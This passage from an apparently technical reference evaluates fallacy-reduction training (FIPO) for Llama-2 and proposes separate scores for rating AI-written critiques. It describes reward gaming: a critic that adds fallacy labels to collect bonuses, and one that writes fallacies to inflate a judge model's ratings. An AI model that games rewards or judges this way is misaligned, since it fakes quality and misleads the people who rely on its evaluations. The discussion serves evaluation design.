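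The improvement looks less general when broken down by fallacy. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2's arguments in which GPT-4 found each type of fallacy. The last two columns cover 100 arguments on topics from a different source, the debate website Debatepedia.

| Fallacy | Test topics, before | Test topics, FIPO | Debatepedia, before | Debatepedia, FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5 | 7 | 17 | 18 |
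| Irrelevance | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Appeal to emotion | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 12 |
| False dilemma | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 7 |
| All types | 34.5 | 17 | 58 | 45 |

On the test topics, faulty generalisation fell by more than the overall fallacy rate, because some other types became more common. On Debatepedia, faulty generalisation didn't fall at all. The overall rate still dropped by 13 points, but with only 100 arguments, that could be chance.

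It is also unclear how well GPT-4 measured fallacies. A majority of crowd workers agreed with its verdict in 95.5% of cases, but they saw the verdict before judging. When three workers chose a label independently, at least two picked the same one in only 47% of 200 cases. Some of GPT-4's printed verdicts are hard to defend. It called "Surrogacies are not safe" a faulty generalisation but found no fallacy in "Compensation should not be decided by companies," although both are claims with no reasoning to assess.

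Crowd workers judged argument quality separately, by comparing FIPO's arguments with those from the imitation-only version. They preferred FIPO's argument 46% of the time and the other argument 23% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is better evidence that FIPO improved the arguments, though the instructions emphasised staying on topic and taking the right side. Mouchel and colleagues also found that raising λ above the value they chose reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse in their tuning comparisons, so a developer who looked only at the fallacy rate would have chosen the worse model.

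The risk is greater for critiques if the reward depends on naming fallacies. In the earlier example, a model rewarded with a point for each correct name would learn to write A and B instead of C. Combining the two scores helps only if correct names add little to the reward. If the reward is strength times centrality plus a bonus for a correct name, B scores 0.16 plus the bonus and C scores 0.72, so B gets a higher reward whenever the bonus is above 0.56.

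A model could get an even higher reward by writing C and adding "This is *post hoc* reasoning." That would do little harm here, but the model would also have an incentive to attach a likely label to every critique. Making the penalty for a wrong label as large as the bonus for a right one wouldn't fully solve this, because guessing would still raise the expected reward whenever a label was more likely right than wrong.

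A more promising approach would be to train on pairs like FIPO's, but with critiques instead of arguments. The better critique in each pair would address the actual position, and the worse one would attack a straw man of it. The model would then learn to avoid a fallacy in its own reasoning and would get no reward for naming one. Mouchel and colleagues didn't train models to write critiques, so their results don't show whether this would work. Developers would still need separate ratings of the critiques, since a model can avoid straw men by making only safe and trivial objections.

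### Reporting the scores separately

The following scheme is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard. Evaluators would report seven scores for each critic and wouldn't combine them:

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Faults located | Share of planted fallacies for which the critique identifies the faulty step |
| Faults explained | Share for which it also gives a correct reason that applies to this argument |
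| False charges | Share of scheme-matched good arguments that the critic accuses of a fault they don't have |
| Damage to the position | Average strength times centrality on a separate set of real arguments |
| Factual accuracy | Share of the critique's checkable claims that are true |
| Fallacies in the critique | Average number per critique that a person confirms after seeing the position |
| Repair | Share of critiques that suggest a change which would meet their own objection |

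Factual accuracy has its own row because an objection like C fails if the critic invented its figures.

An average would mislead, as two invented critics show. The first locates 90% of planted faults but explains only 30%, makes false charges against 55% of good arguments, and averages 0.20 for damage. The second locates 70% and explains 60%, makes false charges against 15%, and averages 0.45 for damage. Averaging the location and damage scores gives 0.55 for the first critic and 0.575 for the second, which are nearly equal. But an author who wanted help with a draft would be much better off with the second critic, while an editor who planned to check every suspicious passage anyway might prefer the first.

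The report should also identify who or what rated the critiques. If a judge model did, readers need to know how closely its ratings match those of experts and how much the judge's ratings rise when someone adds a fallacy to a critique. Without those figures, a high damage score could mean that the critic has learned to write fallacies that raise the judge's ratings.
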